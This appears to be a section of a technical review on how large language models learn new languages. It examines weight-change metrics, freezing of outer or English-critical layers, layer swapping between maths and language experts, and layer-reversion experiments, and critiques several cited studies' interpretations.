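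The *Language Confusion Gate* is a small network that blocks tokens from the wrong group of languages. Without it, 8.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's translations contained stray Latin characters. A gate trained on the model's ordinary scores reduced this to 5.7%, and one trained on scores corrected for vector length reduced it to 2.9%. The correction evidently helps, but the gate also learns from the context, so these results don't prove that vector length is the main cause of the stray characters.

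Nie and colleagues' neuron edits can't show which of the two accounts is right, because switching off neurons that promote English should help whether those neurons encode a general preference for English or a mistaken choice of language.

Other results are harder to explain by a general preference. English and Chinese tokens both tend to have long vectors, so length can't explain confusion between those two languages, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues point out. Vector length also doesn't always increase with token frequency. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that, early in a small model's training, length increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then decreased. The most common English words therefore may not have the greatest advantage.

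A fixed preference also can't change in the middle of a response, yet reasoning models mix languages while reasoning and then mostly answer in the prompt's language, using the same output matrix for both. A preference for English doesn't explain how Dumas and colleagues' patching could switch Llama 2 from Chinese to Italian either, so something in the activations must specify the language.

Both accounts are probably right in part. The context signals which language to write in, and English has an advantage when that signal is weak. The model doesn't need a separate set of circuits for each language to use this signal. It could learn Basque by reusing its existing concepts and adding a few features that select Basque words, which would count as extension.

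Three experiments would help to separate the two influences:

- **Correct the scores for vector length at Llama 3's confusion points.** If the right language then wins, this simple bias was enough to cause the error. If English stays ahead, the cause lies in the activations.
- **Switch off the neurons found with Arabic prompts while the model answers in Korean.** A general preference for English predicts a similar improvement in both languages, whereas a fault specific to Arabic predicts little improvement in Korean.
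- **Compare the language signal in successful and failed responses.** Qian and Scherrer's patching method could measure how well each response's activations make another prompt produce the intended language. If the signal is equally strong in both, a competing preference is the likelier culprit.

To find out what adaptation changes, researchers would need to run these tests on the same model before and after continued pretraining, and again after instruction tuning.

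## Which weights change when a language is added?

If an English-centred model learns Basque by reusing its middle layers, most of the change should be in the embeddings and the layers nearest the input and output. Researchers can check this by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. The result depends heavily on how they summarise millions of differences, and the matrix that changes most isn't necessarily the one that matters most for Basque.

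### Measuring the change

Let W be a matrix with n weights before training and W′ the same matrix afterwards. Three measures are common:

absolute distance = ‖W′ − W‖ = √( Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)² )

relative distance = ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖

mean change = (1/n) Σ |w′ᵢ − wᵢ|

Absolute distance grows with the size of the matrix. Suppose training changes each of the 1 million weights in an attention matrix by 0.002, and each of the 25 million weights in a feed-forward matrix by 0.001. The absolute distances are 2 and 5, so the feed-forward matrix appears to have changed more, although each of its weights changed half as much. The other two measures adjust for matrix size.

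None of the three shows how much a change affects the model's output. An attention head applies a value matrix and then an output matrix, so doubling one and halving the other changes both a great deal but leaves the head's output the same. Updates made in actual training can also be unnecessary. *Diffract*, a study of continued pretraining on maths, code and other text, found that removing up to 60% of the updates to attention heads caused no measurable loss of quality. But small changes can have large effects. When Nie and colleagues switched off 100 neurons in Llama 3 8B, about 0.02% of the total, the share of lines in the right language more than doubled.

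A small weight change can even be a sign that earlier training prepared the model well. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) trained models on music, artificial grammars or other structured data before training them on language. When the first stage was useful, the models needed a smaller relative weight change to learn language, about 0.34 on average. Another kind of data changed the weights a lot in the first stage, but they then had to change as much as those of a model with random starting weights. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) makes a similar point about facts. When a model is trained on many paraphrases, some of the weight change seems to go toward differences in wording.

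### The Tibetan study

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, measured the changes in a Qwen model with 3 to 4 billion parameters (the paper names both Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B). They trained it on 200,000 Tibetan texts, then on 50,000 instruction examples, most of them in Tibetan. Perplexity on Tibetan fell from 2.98 to 1.61 and then to 1.54. Translation from Chinese remained very poor, scoring 6.6 out of 100 on chrF, which measures matching character sequences.

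The input embeddings and the output matrix changed the most. The gate matrices, which help determine how active each neuron is, changed the next most in the feed-forward blocks of layers 21 to 23. This seems to fit the idea that learning a new language mostly requires new inputs and outputs.

But the researchers used absolute distance, which tends to be larger for big matrices like these. The embedding matrix has over 300 million weights, far more than any other. The optimizer, AdamW, also rescales updates so that weights with large and small gradients tend to move by similar amounts, which makes absolute distance depend even more on matrix size. Both Qwen models were released with one shared matrix for the embeddings and the output, so the two largest changes may be the same change counted twice.

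The study also reports a correlation of about 1.0 between the weight changes in the two training stages. Chen, Lai and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning consolidated what the model had learned in continued pretraining. Their average distances suggest a simpler explanation:

| Models compared | Average distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original and after continued pretraining | 2.29 | 28.6 |
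| Original and after instruction tuning | 2.33 | 30.1 |
| After continued pretraining and after instruction tuning | 0.358 | 4.07 |

The second stage changed the weights little, partly because its learning rate was a fifth of the first stage's. If the researchers measured both stages' changes from the original model, the second measurement includes the first, which almost guarantees a correlation near 1.0. If they measured the second stage separately, large matrices would still tend to move large distances in both stages.

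A correlation between distances also can't show whether the two stages moved the weights in the same direction. The average total distance would be about 2.65 if they had, and about 2.32 if the second stage had moved at right angles to the first. The reported total is 2.33, close to the right-angle figure, but this check is crude because it uses averages over many matrices. The largest distances, which probably belong to the embeddings, suggest some alignment, with a total of 30.1 compared with 28.9 for right angles and 32.7 for the same direction. A proper test would calculate the angle between the two updates in each matrix.

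### Why other studies find more change in attention

In *CoCo-CoLa*, Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) fine-tuned three Llama 3 models to answer the same factual questions in seven languages and found the largest weight changes in attention. Attention changed most in the last 6 layers of the 1-billion-parameter model and the last 14 layers of the two larger ones. In the two smaller models, the feed-forward blocks in these layers also changed substantially for every language except English. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) also reports large changes in attention, especially in the value and output matrices of a model tuned on Bengali.

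The choice of metric could explain much of the disagreement. Rahmati and colleagues used mean change, which, unlike absolute distance, is not higher for feed-forward matrices simply because they are large. As in the example above, the same model could show more change in attention when measured by mean change and more in the feed-forward blocks when measured by absolute distance.

The training also differed. The Llama models could already process the seven languages and were trained to retrieve answers, whereas the Qwen model was trained to predict Tibetan text. The mix of data can also affect how far the weights move. Elhady and colleagues found that they moved much further when English was left out of continued pretraining. A higher learning rate usually increases the distance too, so absolute distances from different studies are hard to compare.

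Other studies measure activations, which can change even in layers whose weights stay fixed, because each layer receives the changed output of earlier ones. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) found that fine-tuning for translation changed activations most in the middle layers, where their similarity to the original model's activations was still 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) studied a model that sends each token through a few of many feed-forward blocks. By contrast, the blocks this model used after continued pretraining differed between languages mainly in the final layers.

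Tran, Tran and colleagues conclude in *Disentangling Continued Pre-Training* that the interface layers adapt to the new tokens while the semantic hub keeps its abilities. Researchers can test such a claim by freezing some weights and checking whether the model still learns the language.

### Training only the outer layers

Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, propose a method called LayRA, which trains the first ten layers, the last two, the embeddings and the output matrix. It freezes everything in between. Within the chosen layers, LayRA uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original matrix and learns a limited correction to it:

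W′ = W + (α/r) B A

A and B are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension and α sets the strength of the correction. With r = 8, as in LayRA, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 66,000 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Swahili, Galician or Urdu, using about 1.2 billion tokens of each and no replay. The results below, after training on Swahili, are from a test that asks which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect, where guessing would score 50%.

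| Training | Swahili | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 87.0% | 81.4% |
| All weights | 66.8% | 72.0% | 57.4% |
| First and last layers, embeddings and output matrix | 66.0% | 83.0% | 60.2% |
| LoRA in all layers | 66.2% | 88.0% | 70.6% |
| LayRA | 64.6% | 87.0% | 69.6% |

The third row is the best evidence for reuse. With 30 of its 32 layers frozen, the model learned almost as much Swahili as it did with all of them trainable, so the middle layers evidently didn't have to change for this test. However, the test only requires choosing between two answers, so it doesn't show whether the model could write good Swahili.

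LoRA in all layers protected English and Spanish about as well as LayRA did, so most of the protection here must come from limiting the size of the weight changes rather than from freezing the middle layers. Spanish scores also fell by over 20 points when only the outermost layers, the embeddings and the output matrix changed. A model can therefore lose much of an old language even when its middle layers stay fixed.

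Galician, which is close to Spanish and Portuguese, gave better results. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, LayRA raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.0% in Galician and from 54.9% to 55.8% in English, but accuracy in Spanish fell from 51.3% to 50.6%. The researchers chose the split of ten early and two late layers by testing combinations on Swahili. They did not test training twelve middle layers instead, which would have shown whether the position of the layers matters or only their number.

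*Enemray* (Ahmed, 2026) applied the same split to Hassaniya, a variety of Arabic spoken mainly in Mauritania. Continued pretraining changed 12 of the 42 layers in the starting model, Gemma 4 E4B. Unlike LayRA, it left the embeddings and output matrix frozen. Ahmed then added 70% of the resulting weight change to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma and trained all 42 layers on conversations, nearly all of them in or about Hassaniya.

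Translation from English into Hassaniya improved from 8.8 to 12.6 on spBLEU, which scores matching word fragments from 0 to 100. Translation in the other direction improved from 21.9 to 29.5. The model kept 95.5% of its original accuracy on school maths problems and 91.3% on a test of general knowledge. Its success rate on programming problems fell from 88.4% to 74.4%, but was 87.8% when Ahmed let it reason before answering.

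These results show that the whole procedure works, but they provide little evidence about the 12 layers. The final stage trained every layer and included translation examples, so it could account for much of the gain and much of the loss. Training all layers from the start in another version would help separate the effect of the 12 layers from that of the final stage.

### Freezing the weights that English uses most

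Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, choose which weights to freeze by their importance for English, regardless of depth. They run the model on 500 English examples and score each weight:

importance of w_ij = |w_ij| · ‖x_j‖

Here x_j contains the values of input feature j over the examples. A weight scores highly if it is large and its input is often strongly active. The weights in each column of the matrix multiply the same input. The method adds up the scores in each column, freezes the half of the columns with the highest totals, and trains the rest, along with all the embeddings and the output matrix.

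The researchers adapted the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models to Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo, using 200 million tokens of each. The table gives averages over the five languages for the 7-billion-parameter model. Translation from English into the new language is scored from 0 to 100.

| Training | English chat and instructions, relative loss | Translation | Reading comprehension in the new language |
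|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.1 | 33.4% |
| All weights | 34.1% | 30.7 | 39.3% |
| Random half of columns frozen | 18.2% | 30.2 | 39.4% |
| Most important half frozen | 5.9% | 31.0 | 40.3% |

The choice of columns hardly affects how well the model learns the new language, but it greatly affects how much English it loses. The model can apparently store what it learns in many places, but its English abilities depend on particular weights.

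The frozen half still runs and can supply existing features to the trainable half, so good performance in the new language does not prove that the model has built parallel circuits. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not trace the circuits or switch off the frozen columns on Igbo text to test whether the model uses them.

Freezing more than half protects English further, but for Igbo, scores on a broad knowledge test began to fall sharply once the frozen share passed 37.5%. Freezing scattered individual weights protected English much less than freezing whole columns did. The model followed 67.5% of English instructions before training on Igbo. After training, it followed 67.0% with columns frozen and 45.7% with individual weights frozen.

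### Which layers should stay frozen?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, trained Qwen3-0.6B on 262 billion tokens of Chinese text, updating either the first half of the layers, the second half, or all of them. On C-Eval, a multiple-choice exam in Chinese, training only the first half gave 29.4%, training all layers gave 26.6%, and training only the second half gave 25.4%. Training only the first half also gave the best score on a second exam.

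This is weak evidence for freezing the late layers. Guessing gives 25% on four-option questions, so two of the three models had learned or kept almost nothing that the exam could measure. The main comparison omits the score of the original model, which already knew Chinese, so the best option may simply have damaged that knowledge the least. Wu, Liu and colleagues also did not measure the loss in English or other languages.

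The argument for freezing the later layers rests partly on using the logit lens to see where the probability of the final answer changes. The logit lens relies on the final output matrix, so it naturally finds clearer answers in layers near the end of the model. Because an exam requires only the letter of an answer, it can't show whether freezing the late layers prevents a model from learning to write a new language.

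Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, tested the middle layers more directly. They trained Gemma 3 4B separately on five language families, with 5 billion tokens for each. Average perplexity fell from 10.19 to 7.30 when they trained all 34 layers, and to 7.56 when they froze layers 10 to 15. Reading comprehension accuracy was 69.9% before training, 69.6% with all layers trained and 71.2% with the middle layers frozen. Training the middle layers therefore slightly improved text prediction but did not improve reading comprehension.

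Training the middle layers can work best when the goal is to transfer knowledge between languages. *CCL-XCoT* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-7B for this in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and counted the answers that contained no invented facts. Training only layers 9 to 19 worked better than training the last layers or the whole model, while training only the early layers made the results worse. Linking facts across languages may require changes in the layers that represent meaning, even if learning to read a language does not.

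### New tokens and their embeddings

A model can reuse every layer and still need new embeddings. If developers add Basque tokens to its vocabulary, they have to train an embedding for each one and usually a matching set of weights in the output matrix.

Averaging over the whole embedding matrix can hide large changes to a few embeddings. Suppose the new language uses 1% of the tokens, all embeddings have the same length, and training moves each of that 1% by half its length and leaves the rest unchanged. The relative distance for the whole matrix is then only 5%. Measuring the embeddings of the new language's tokens separately avoids this problem. Tokens newly added to the vocabulary, however, have no meaningful starting point for calculating relative distance.

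If no tokens are added for a new language, the tokenizer may split its words into many pieces. Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues found in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) that Qwen3.5's tokenizer produces 2.6 times as many tokens for Yoruba as for the same text in English. For some languages in non-Latin scripts, the OLMo tokenizer produces ten times as many. The early layers then have to assemble the pieces into words before the model can use the features for the words' meanings.

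This may explain why Urdu was the hardest language for LayRA on Llama 3.1. Urdu is closely related to Hindi, which Llama supports, but the two use different scripts. With LayRA, accuracy in Urdu rose only from 58.8% to 61.0% on the cause-and-effect test and from 54.3% to 54.9% on recognising paraphrases. Owodunni and Kumar attribute this to the tokenizer, which breaks Urdu into too many fragments. Qwen 2.5, which supports Arabic script, kept its old languages better after training on Urdu than after training on Swahili.

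Script may likewise explain why Enemray improved with frozen embeddings. Hassaniya can use the Arabic tokens already in Gemma 4's vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. In the Tibetan study, the tokenizer also covered the script, but the embeddings still changed. A tokenizer that covers the script reduces the need for new embeddings, but the existing ones may still be poor.

Owodunni and Kumar note that adding tokens to a model's vocabulary tends to worsen forgetting and changes the model's shape, so developers can no longer simply average its weights with those of the original.

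### Models with more than one kind of attention

Many recent open models use hybrid attention. Most of their layers use a recurrent mechanism that summarises the earlier text in a fixed-size state, while a few use full attention, which can access every earlier token. Layers at similar depths may therefore have quite different roles.

Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues compared four hybrid models, which have both recurrent and full-attention layers, with similar models that have no recurrent layers. They measured how closely the representations of English sentences matched those of their translations into 13 languages. In the models without recurrent layers, the match improved smoothly up to the middle layers and declined near the output. In the hybrids, it changed abruptly around the full-attention layers, especially the first one.

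The order of the layers also affected learning. The researchers converted Qwen3-4B into five hybrid versions, each with full attention in a quarter of its layers, and trained them on 1 billion tokens to imitate the original. One followed the usual design, which begins with recurrent layers. The other four began with full attention, and all matched its final result after about 40% of the training or less. In the version that differed least from the usual design, the largest gains were in languages such as Telugu, Tamil and Burmese, perhaps because full attention helps the first layer combine fragments into words.

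Hybrid models therefore still build shared representations, but a rule based only on depth may suit them poorly. Granite-4.0-H has 40 layers, with full attention in layers 4, 14, 24 and 34. Of these four, LayRA's split would train only layer 4. Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues measured representations rather than changes in weights, so it remains unclear whether learning a new language would mostly change the full-attention layers, the recurrent layers or the outer layers of either kind.

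## What happens when layers are swapped between models or restored?

Weight measurements show where training changed a model, but not whether the model depends on those changes. Two kinds of experiment test this directly. In layer swapping, researchers combine layers from two models trained from the same starting model. In layer reversion, they restore some of an adapted model's layers to their weights from before the adaptation.

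Suppose an English-centred model is trained on Basque and its middle layers are then restored to their earlier weights. If the model still handles Basque well, it was probably reusing its existing circuits in those layers. Severe damage to Basque but not to English would suggest that it had built separate circuits for Basque, and a partial loss would suggest that it had extended existing ones. A failed swap is harder to interpret than a successful one, because a mismatch between the swapped layers and the rest of the model can also cause failure.

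### Joining a Swahili model to a maths model

Developers can find plenty of English maths problems with worked answers, but few in Swahili or Telugu. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues tried to get round this shortage by training several copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 30,000 to 40,000 examples each. They trained some copies as maths experts on English word problems, and others as language experts on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese, which included translation and question answering but no maths.

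In the language experts, attention changed most, especially in the first and last couple of layers, while the feed-forward blocks hardly changed until the last few layers. In the maths experts, the first 16 of the 32 layers stayed almost the same, and both attention and the feed-forward blocks changed in the second half.

The layers that changed most were not always needed for a model's improvement. The maths experts kept their improvement when the researchers restored the first five layers and the last two to their original weights, even though the last two were among the most altered in one expert. This suggested that a merged model could take those layers from a language expert instead.

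This result is weaker evidence that maths depends on the middle layers in particular. Seven layers are 22% of the model, and the researchers could also restore 20% to 30% of the weights by choosing those that had changed least, regardless of which layers they were in. Perhaps any seven layers of the maths experts could have been replaced without much harm to their maths performance.

The researchers built the merged model by replacing the first three to five layers of a maths expert, and up to two of its last layers, with those of a language expert. They could also average the two experts' weights in a transition zone of one or two layers at each join. Averaging also worked best for the embeddings and the output matrix.

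The table gives the models' average accuracy, with the default swapping settings, on grade-school maths problems that translators put into each language.

| Language | Original model | Language experts | Maths experts | All weights averaged | Layers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 29.3% | 32.4% |
| Telugu | 12.0% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| Bengali | 29.2% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 36.8% | 37.1% |
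| Japanese | 33.6% | 35.9% | 42.7% | 38.7% | 38.5% |

Swapping beat both experts by about 3 points in Swahili and Telugu, but the maths experts alone did better in Bengali and Japanese. With the best choice of layers, swapping moved slightly ahead in Bengali (38.7%) but stayed behind in Japanese (40.1%). Models trained on the Swahili and maths data together scored 32.1% in Swahili, so swapping had little advantage on average.

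The maths experts, which were trained only on English problems, provide some of the best evidence for reuse. Their accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points in Telugu, Bengali and Japanese and by 5 in Swahili, compared with 10 in English, so much of what they learned was available in other languages straight away. The swaps also show that the maths layers still work when the layers around them come from a model trained on Swahili. This would be surprising if the model solved Swahili problems with a separate set of maths circuits.

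But some of the improvement may have little to do with maths. The original Llama had no instruction tuning, so the English examples could also have taught it to work through a problem and present an answer in the expected form.

### A follow-up with stronger starting models

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, Bandarkar and Peng (2025) reduced this problem by starting from four instruction-tuned models: Falcon 3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya Expanse 8B. They trained maths and language experts on about 80,000 examples each and tested them in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

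The gains were much smaller. Average accuracy in the three languages was 19.0% before training, 19.6% after English maths training and 20.3% after training on the target language. Training on a mix of the two datasets gave 20.4%, and layer swapping gave 21.5%. English maths training raised accuracy in English by 2.9 points but in the other languages by only 0.6, so the transfer in the first study may have depended partly on learning how to answer. The newer models had also been trained on a lot of maths beforehand, which left less for them to learn in any language.

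Bandarkar and Peng also ran the control that the first study lacked. They trained the models on English maths while freezing some layers, or trained every layer and restored some afterwards. These are the average English scores, compared with 78.4% before training:

| Layers that kept their maths training | Other layers frozen | Other layers restored afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80.1% | 80.1% |
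| All except the first 6 and last 2 | 79.7% | 80.0% |
| All except the first 8 and last 4 | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Only the first 8 and last 4 | 78.2% | 78.9% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the middle layers. Training only the outer layers gave no improvement, so the choice of layers matters. But the whole improvement is under 2 points, and full training on the same maths data scores 81.3% elsewhere in the study. Differences of a few tenths of a point between freezing and restoring could easily be noise.

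These experiments show where a model stores an improvement in maths, and that this improvement is compatible with outer layers trained on another language. A more basic limitation for the question of reuse is that they don't show how a model learns a language, because the language experts learned so little. In the first study, Swahili training raised reading comprehension from 55.3% to 58.4% and the score for translating into Swahili from 12.5 to 13.0.

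Bandarkar and Peng tried continued pretraining only with Qwen2.5 in Bengali. None of their methods raised accuracy on Bengali maths by more than 1.8 points from the initial 37.6%.

### Swapping after continued pretraining

Tran and colleagues studied continued pretraining across several language families, scripts, model sizes and architectures. They swapped layers between base models and versions adapted to a new language. In one case, swapping half the parameters reduced performance by only 0.3%. Replacing attention components reduced it far more.

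A loss of 0.3% would be hard to explain if the swapped half contained parallel circuits for the new language. How strongly this result supports reuse depends on how much the two models' scores differed before the swap. If a base model scores 50% on a Basque test and the adapted model scores 70%, a hybrid that scores 69.8% has kept nearly all of the adapted model's improvement. If the base model already scores 69%, the same hybrid score is very weak evidence of reuse.

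The number of weights replaced can't explain why replacing attention was so harmful. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, attention makes up only about a fifth of each layer's weights, so replacing all of it changes far fewer weights than swapping half the model.

Tran and colleagues conclude that attention routes the adaptation. They also found that attention weights changed more than feed-forward weights and were more closely associated with language-specific neurons. On this account, heads learn to gather the fragments of a Basque word and pass the result to existing feed-forward features, which would be reuse because old circuits receive new inputs. But replacing attention would be just as harmful if some heads had learned a new function, such as tracking Basque case endings, which would be extension. Researchers would have to trace what individual heads do to distinguish reuse from extension.

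The damage may also come partly from a mismatch, since replacing attention alone separates each attention block from the feed-forward block it trained with. Swapping whole layers keeps the two together.

Feed-forward blocks sometimes matter more than attention. *Represented but misread* reports similar swaps between the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2. Restoring the base model's feed-forward blocks in the first 16 layers reversed the effect of tuning almost completely, while restoring its attention blocks reversed it only partly. Learning a language may depend more on attention because the model must combine unfamiliar tokens, whereas instruction tuning uses familiar ones.

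### Restoring layers in a model trained on 32 languages

Ahuja and Blevins provide the most detailed evidence on layer reversion, and their results complicate the idea that a model can always do without changes to its middle layers. Besides models for single language families, they trained one Gemma 3 4B model jointly on 32 languages from all five families. The corpus held 25 billion tokens, but the model may not have seen all of it because they capped training at 50,000 steps.

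Joint training lowered average perplexity from 10.19 to 7.20 and raised the ChrF score for translation from 33.3 to 53.7, but it reduced reading comprehension accuracy from 69.9% to 60.2%.

ChrF compares a translation with a reference by counting the character sequences they share, usually of one to six characters. Precision P is the share of sequences in the translation that also occur in the reference. Recall R is the share of sequences in the reference that also occur in the translation. Both are averages over the six lengths, and the usual version gives recall more weight:

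ChrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

If a model writes the Swahili word "kitabu" (book) where the reference has "vitabu" (books), the two words share five of six characters, four of five character pairs, and so on, down to no six-character sequences. Precision and recall are both 0.59, so the score is 59. A measure that compared whole words would give no credit. Because ChrF gives partial credit, it is useful for languages with many word endings.

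Ahuja and Blevins restored six of Gemma's layers at a time to their original values and left the other 28 as they were after training. The layers are numbered 0 to 33. The changes below are relative to the jointly trained model, and the last two columns show averages across the five families.

| Layers restored | Reading comprehension (points) | Translation, both directions (ChrF) | Into English | From English |
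|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.5 | −6.4 | −0.5 |
| 24–29 | −0.3 | −4.3 | −4.5 | −4.0 |
| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.5 | −23.5 | −13.5 |
| 28–33 | +0.7 | −8.0 | −7.5 | −8.5 |

The comprehension results fit reuse well. Restoring the original layers 10 to 15 in the adapted model improved its answers to questions. If training had moved comprehension of these languages into new circuits in those layers, restoring the original layers should have made the answers worse. But Gemma could already understand most of these languages before it was adapted, so comprehension required few new circuits.

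Perplexity is a better measure of what the model had newly learned. After the researchers restored the original layers 10 to 15, average perplexity rose only from 7.20 to 7.55, so the model kept 88% of its improvement. It kept 95% in Frisian and 92% in Samoan, two languages in which perplexity had fallen by about two thirds. The new versions of these layers therefore contributed to what the model had learned, but most of it didn't depend on them. This looks like reuse of existing circuits with some strengthening, or a modest extension of them.

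It is less clear that the middle layers are special in this respect. Six layers are 18% of the model, so a loss of 12% is only slightly less than expected if every layer had contributed equally. The model trained only on Austronesian languages allows a more direct comparison. Restoring its layers 10 to 15 raised perplexity by about 0.5, whereas restoring layers 27 to 32 raised it by 1.2. The late layers seem to have learned more, as expected if they select words in the new languages.

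### Why did translation suffer?

Restoring layers 10 to 15 improved comprehension but lowered translation scores by 3.5 points. Nearly all of the loss was in translation into English. Translation from English into the other languages, which depends most on being able to write them, fell by only 0.5 points. This makes it less likely that the layers had acquired circuits for the new languages that are needed for translation but not for multiple-choice questions.

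The base model's scores for translation into English are suspiciously low. It scored only 20.2 when translating Afrikaans into English, much lower than expected from a model that answered 73.4% of the Afrikaans comprehension questions correctly. Ahuja and Blevins found that some of its responses ended before it had produced a translation, and adjusted the scoring to compensate, but the model may still have had trouble with the format.

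Results from 22 related languages that the researchers left out of the new data support the same conclusion. Joint training raised perplexity and lowered comprehension in these languages. Translation scores from English hardly changed, at 34.4 before and 34.6 after, but scores into English rose from 31.8 to 51.3. The model probably learned to respond to a translation prompt by producing a translation, since better knowledge of the languages can't explain the improvement. Restoring layers 10 to 15 may have undone part of this learning. If so, the 3.5-point loss is poor evidence that those layers contained new circuits for particular languages.

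The 18.5-point loss from restoring layers 27 to 32 may not be due only to losing control of the output language. Translation from English fell sharply, which fits the evidence that late layers control the output language. But translation into English fell even more, although the model could write English all along.

Part of the damage from restoring layers 27 to 32 probably came from a mismatch with the final layer, 33, which stayed in its adapted form but received inputs from restored layers. Restoring layers 28 to 33, which include five of the same layers as well as the final one, lowered performance by only 8.0 points. Layer 27 alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because restoring layers 24 to 29, which include it, lowered performance by only 4.3 points.

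In the Austronesian model, restoring the same late layers improved translation. The model often produced no translation, and in one run 38.9% of its outputs were empty. Restoration reduced that to 7.0% and raised the translation score from 29.7 to 40.3, even though it made perplexity worse. A change in translation score can therefore reflect how often a model responds, as well as how much of a language it has learned.

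### Restoring layers afterwards or freezing them during training

Freezing layers during training and restoring them afterward can both leave a model with its original layers, but they test different things. Freezing tests whether the model can learn a language without changing those layers, but doesn't show what it would have done if it could have changed them. Restoring tests whether a model that was free to change every layer came to depend on the changes.

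In the models for single language families, restoring layers 10 to 15 after training worked about as well for reading comprehension as freezing them during training. Both gave an average accuracy of about 71%. One would expect freezing to work better, because the rest of the model can adjust to frozen layers during training, whereas restored layers replace the ones it adjusted to.

For translation, restoring layers worked better than freezing them. Ahuja and Blevins chose layers 5 to 10 because restoring those had helped the jointly trained model. In the single-family models, the average score was 44.1 with no restriction, 45.2 after restoration and 43.1 with the layers frozen. Freezing was most harmful in the Romance languages, where the score fell from 54.9 to 49.5. A softer method, which let the layers change but penalised changes away from their original values, scored 42.7.

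Similarly, when Bandarkar and Peng merged maths and language experts, training every layer and then discarding part of the result worked better than training only the layers they intended to keep. The merged models averaged 21.5% on maths in the three target languages, compared with 20.4%. They suggest that the extra weights make it easier for training to find a good solution, even if the finished model doesn't need them. Researchers have also found that removing connections from a network usually works better after training than before.

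This weakens one argument against reuse. If a model learns Basque less well with its middle layers frozen, it doesn't necessarily need new circuits there. Changing those layers during training could instead have helped the other layers learn. One way to test this is to train the model with no layers frozen, then restore the middle layers to their original weights. If the model still handles Basque well, the finished model didn't need the changes to those layers.

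Success with frozen layers is also limited evidence that a model would reuse those layers in full fine-tuning. In *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, Salim, Ku and Pao trained only the outermost quarter of the layers and came within 2% to 3% of full fine-tuning, so the old middle layers were good enough for that purpose. If every layer had been free to change, the model might still have built separate circuits in the middle.

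### Were the two models simply too similar?

A sceptic could argue that swaps succeed only because brief training leaves the two models nearly identical. Let θ be the original weights, a the maths update to the middle layers, b the language update to the outer layers, and f the model's score. If both updates are small enough, they hardly interact:

f(θ + a + b) − f(θ) ≈ [f(θ + a) − f(θ)] + [f(θ + b) − f(θ)]

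The merged model then gets the benefit of both updates, whatever the layers do. If one update adds 5 points and the other adds 3, the merged model gains about 8. This would happen even in a model with entirely separate circuits for each language, so a successful merge wouldn't be evidence of reuse.

The objection applies well to the original layer-swapping study. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues used learning rates between 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁷, and they acknowledge that their experts had probably not diverged much. Adding transition zones between the two experts' layers brought no clear benefit, which is expected if the layers already fitted together. Bandarkar and Peng attribute the success of swapping to the way small updates combine.

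*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) swapped blocks of layers between the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and found only marginal changes in performance, which it attributes to the small differences between the two models' representations. If swapping almost any block makes little difference, a successful swap of the middle layers is not evidence that those layers are special.

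The same problem affects *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026), which swaps parts of individual matrices. Any weight matrix W can be written as a product:

W = U S Vᵀ

A weight matrix can be decomposed into singular vectors, which are directions in its input and output, and singular values, which give the strength of each direction. In one experiment, researchers replaced the singular vectors of fine-tuned models with those of the original model but kept the new singular values, and performance stayed largely the same. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses directions it already has. That would be a clear form of reuse, but the old and new vectors would also be nearly interchangeable if fine-tuning had barely changed the matrices.

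The objection works less well against the Gemma results. Ahuja and Blevins used a learning rate of 0.00005 for joint training, at least 250 times higher than in the original layer-swapping study. Their model's perplexity fell by almost 30%, and its comprehension got much worse. Restoring six layers then changed comprehension by up to 5.9 points and translation by up to 18.5, so the two versions were different enough for the choice of layers to matter. The late layers may also have changed more than the middle ones, which would help to explain why restoring them had a larger effect. But learning a language mainly by changing the late layers is roughly what we would expect from a model that reuses its middle layers.

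Similarity between the two models is therefore a problem only if the adapted model has learned little. The Swahili experts had learned little, and Gemma already knew many of its languages. A stronger test would choose a language the base model can't read and train the model until it reads and writes that language well. If restoring the middle layers still did little harm, the similarity between the old and new layers would be a finding about how the model learned rather than a flaw in the experiment.

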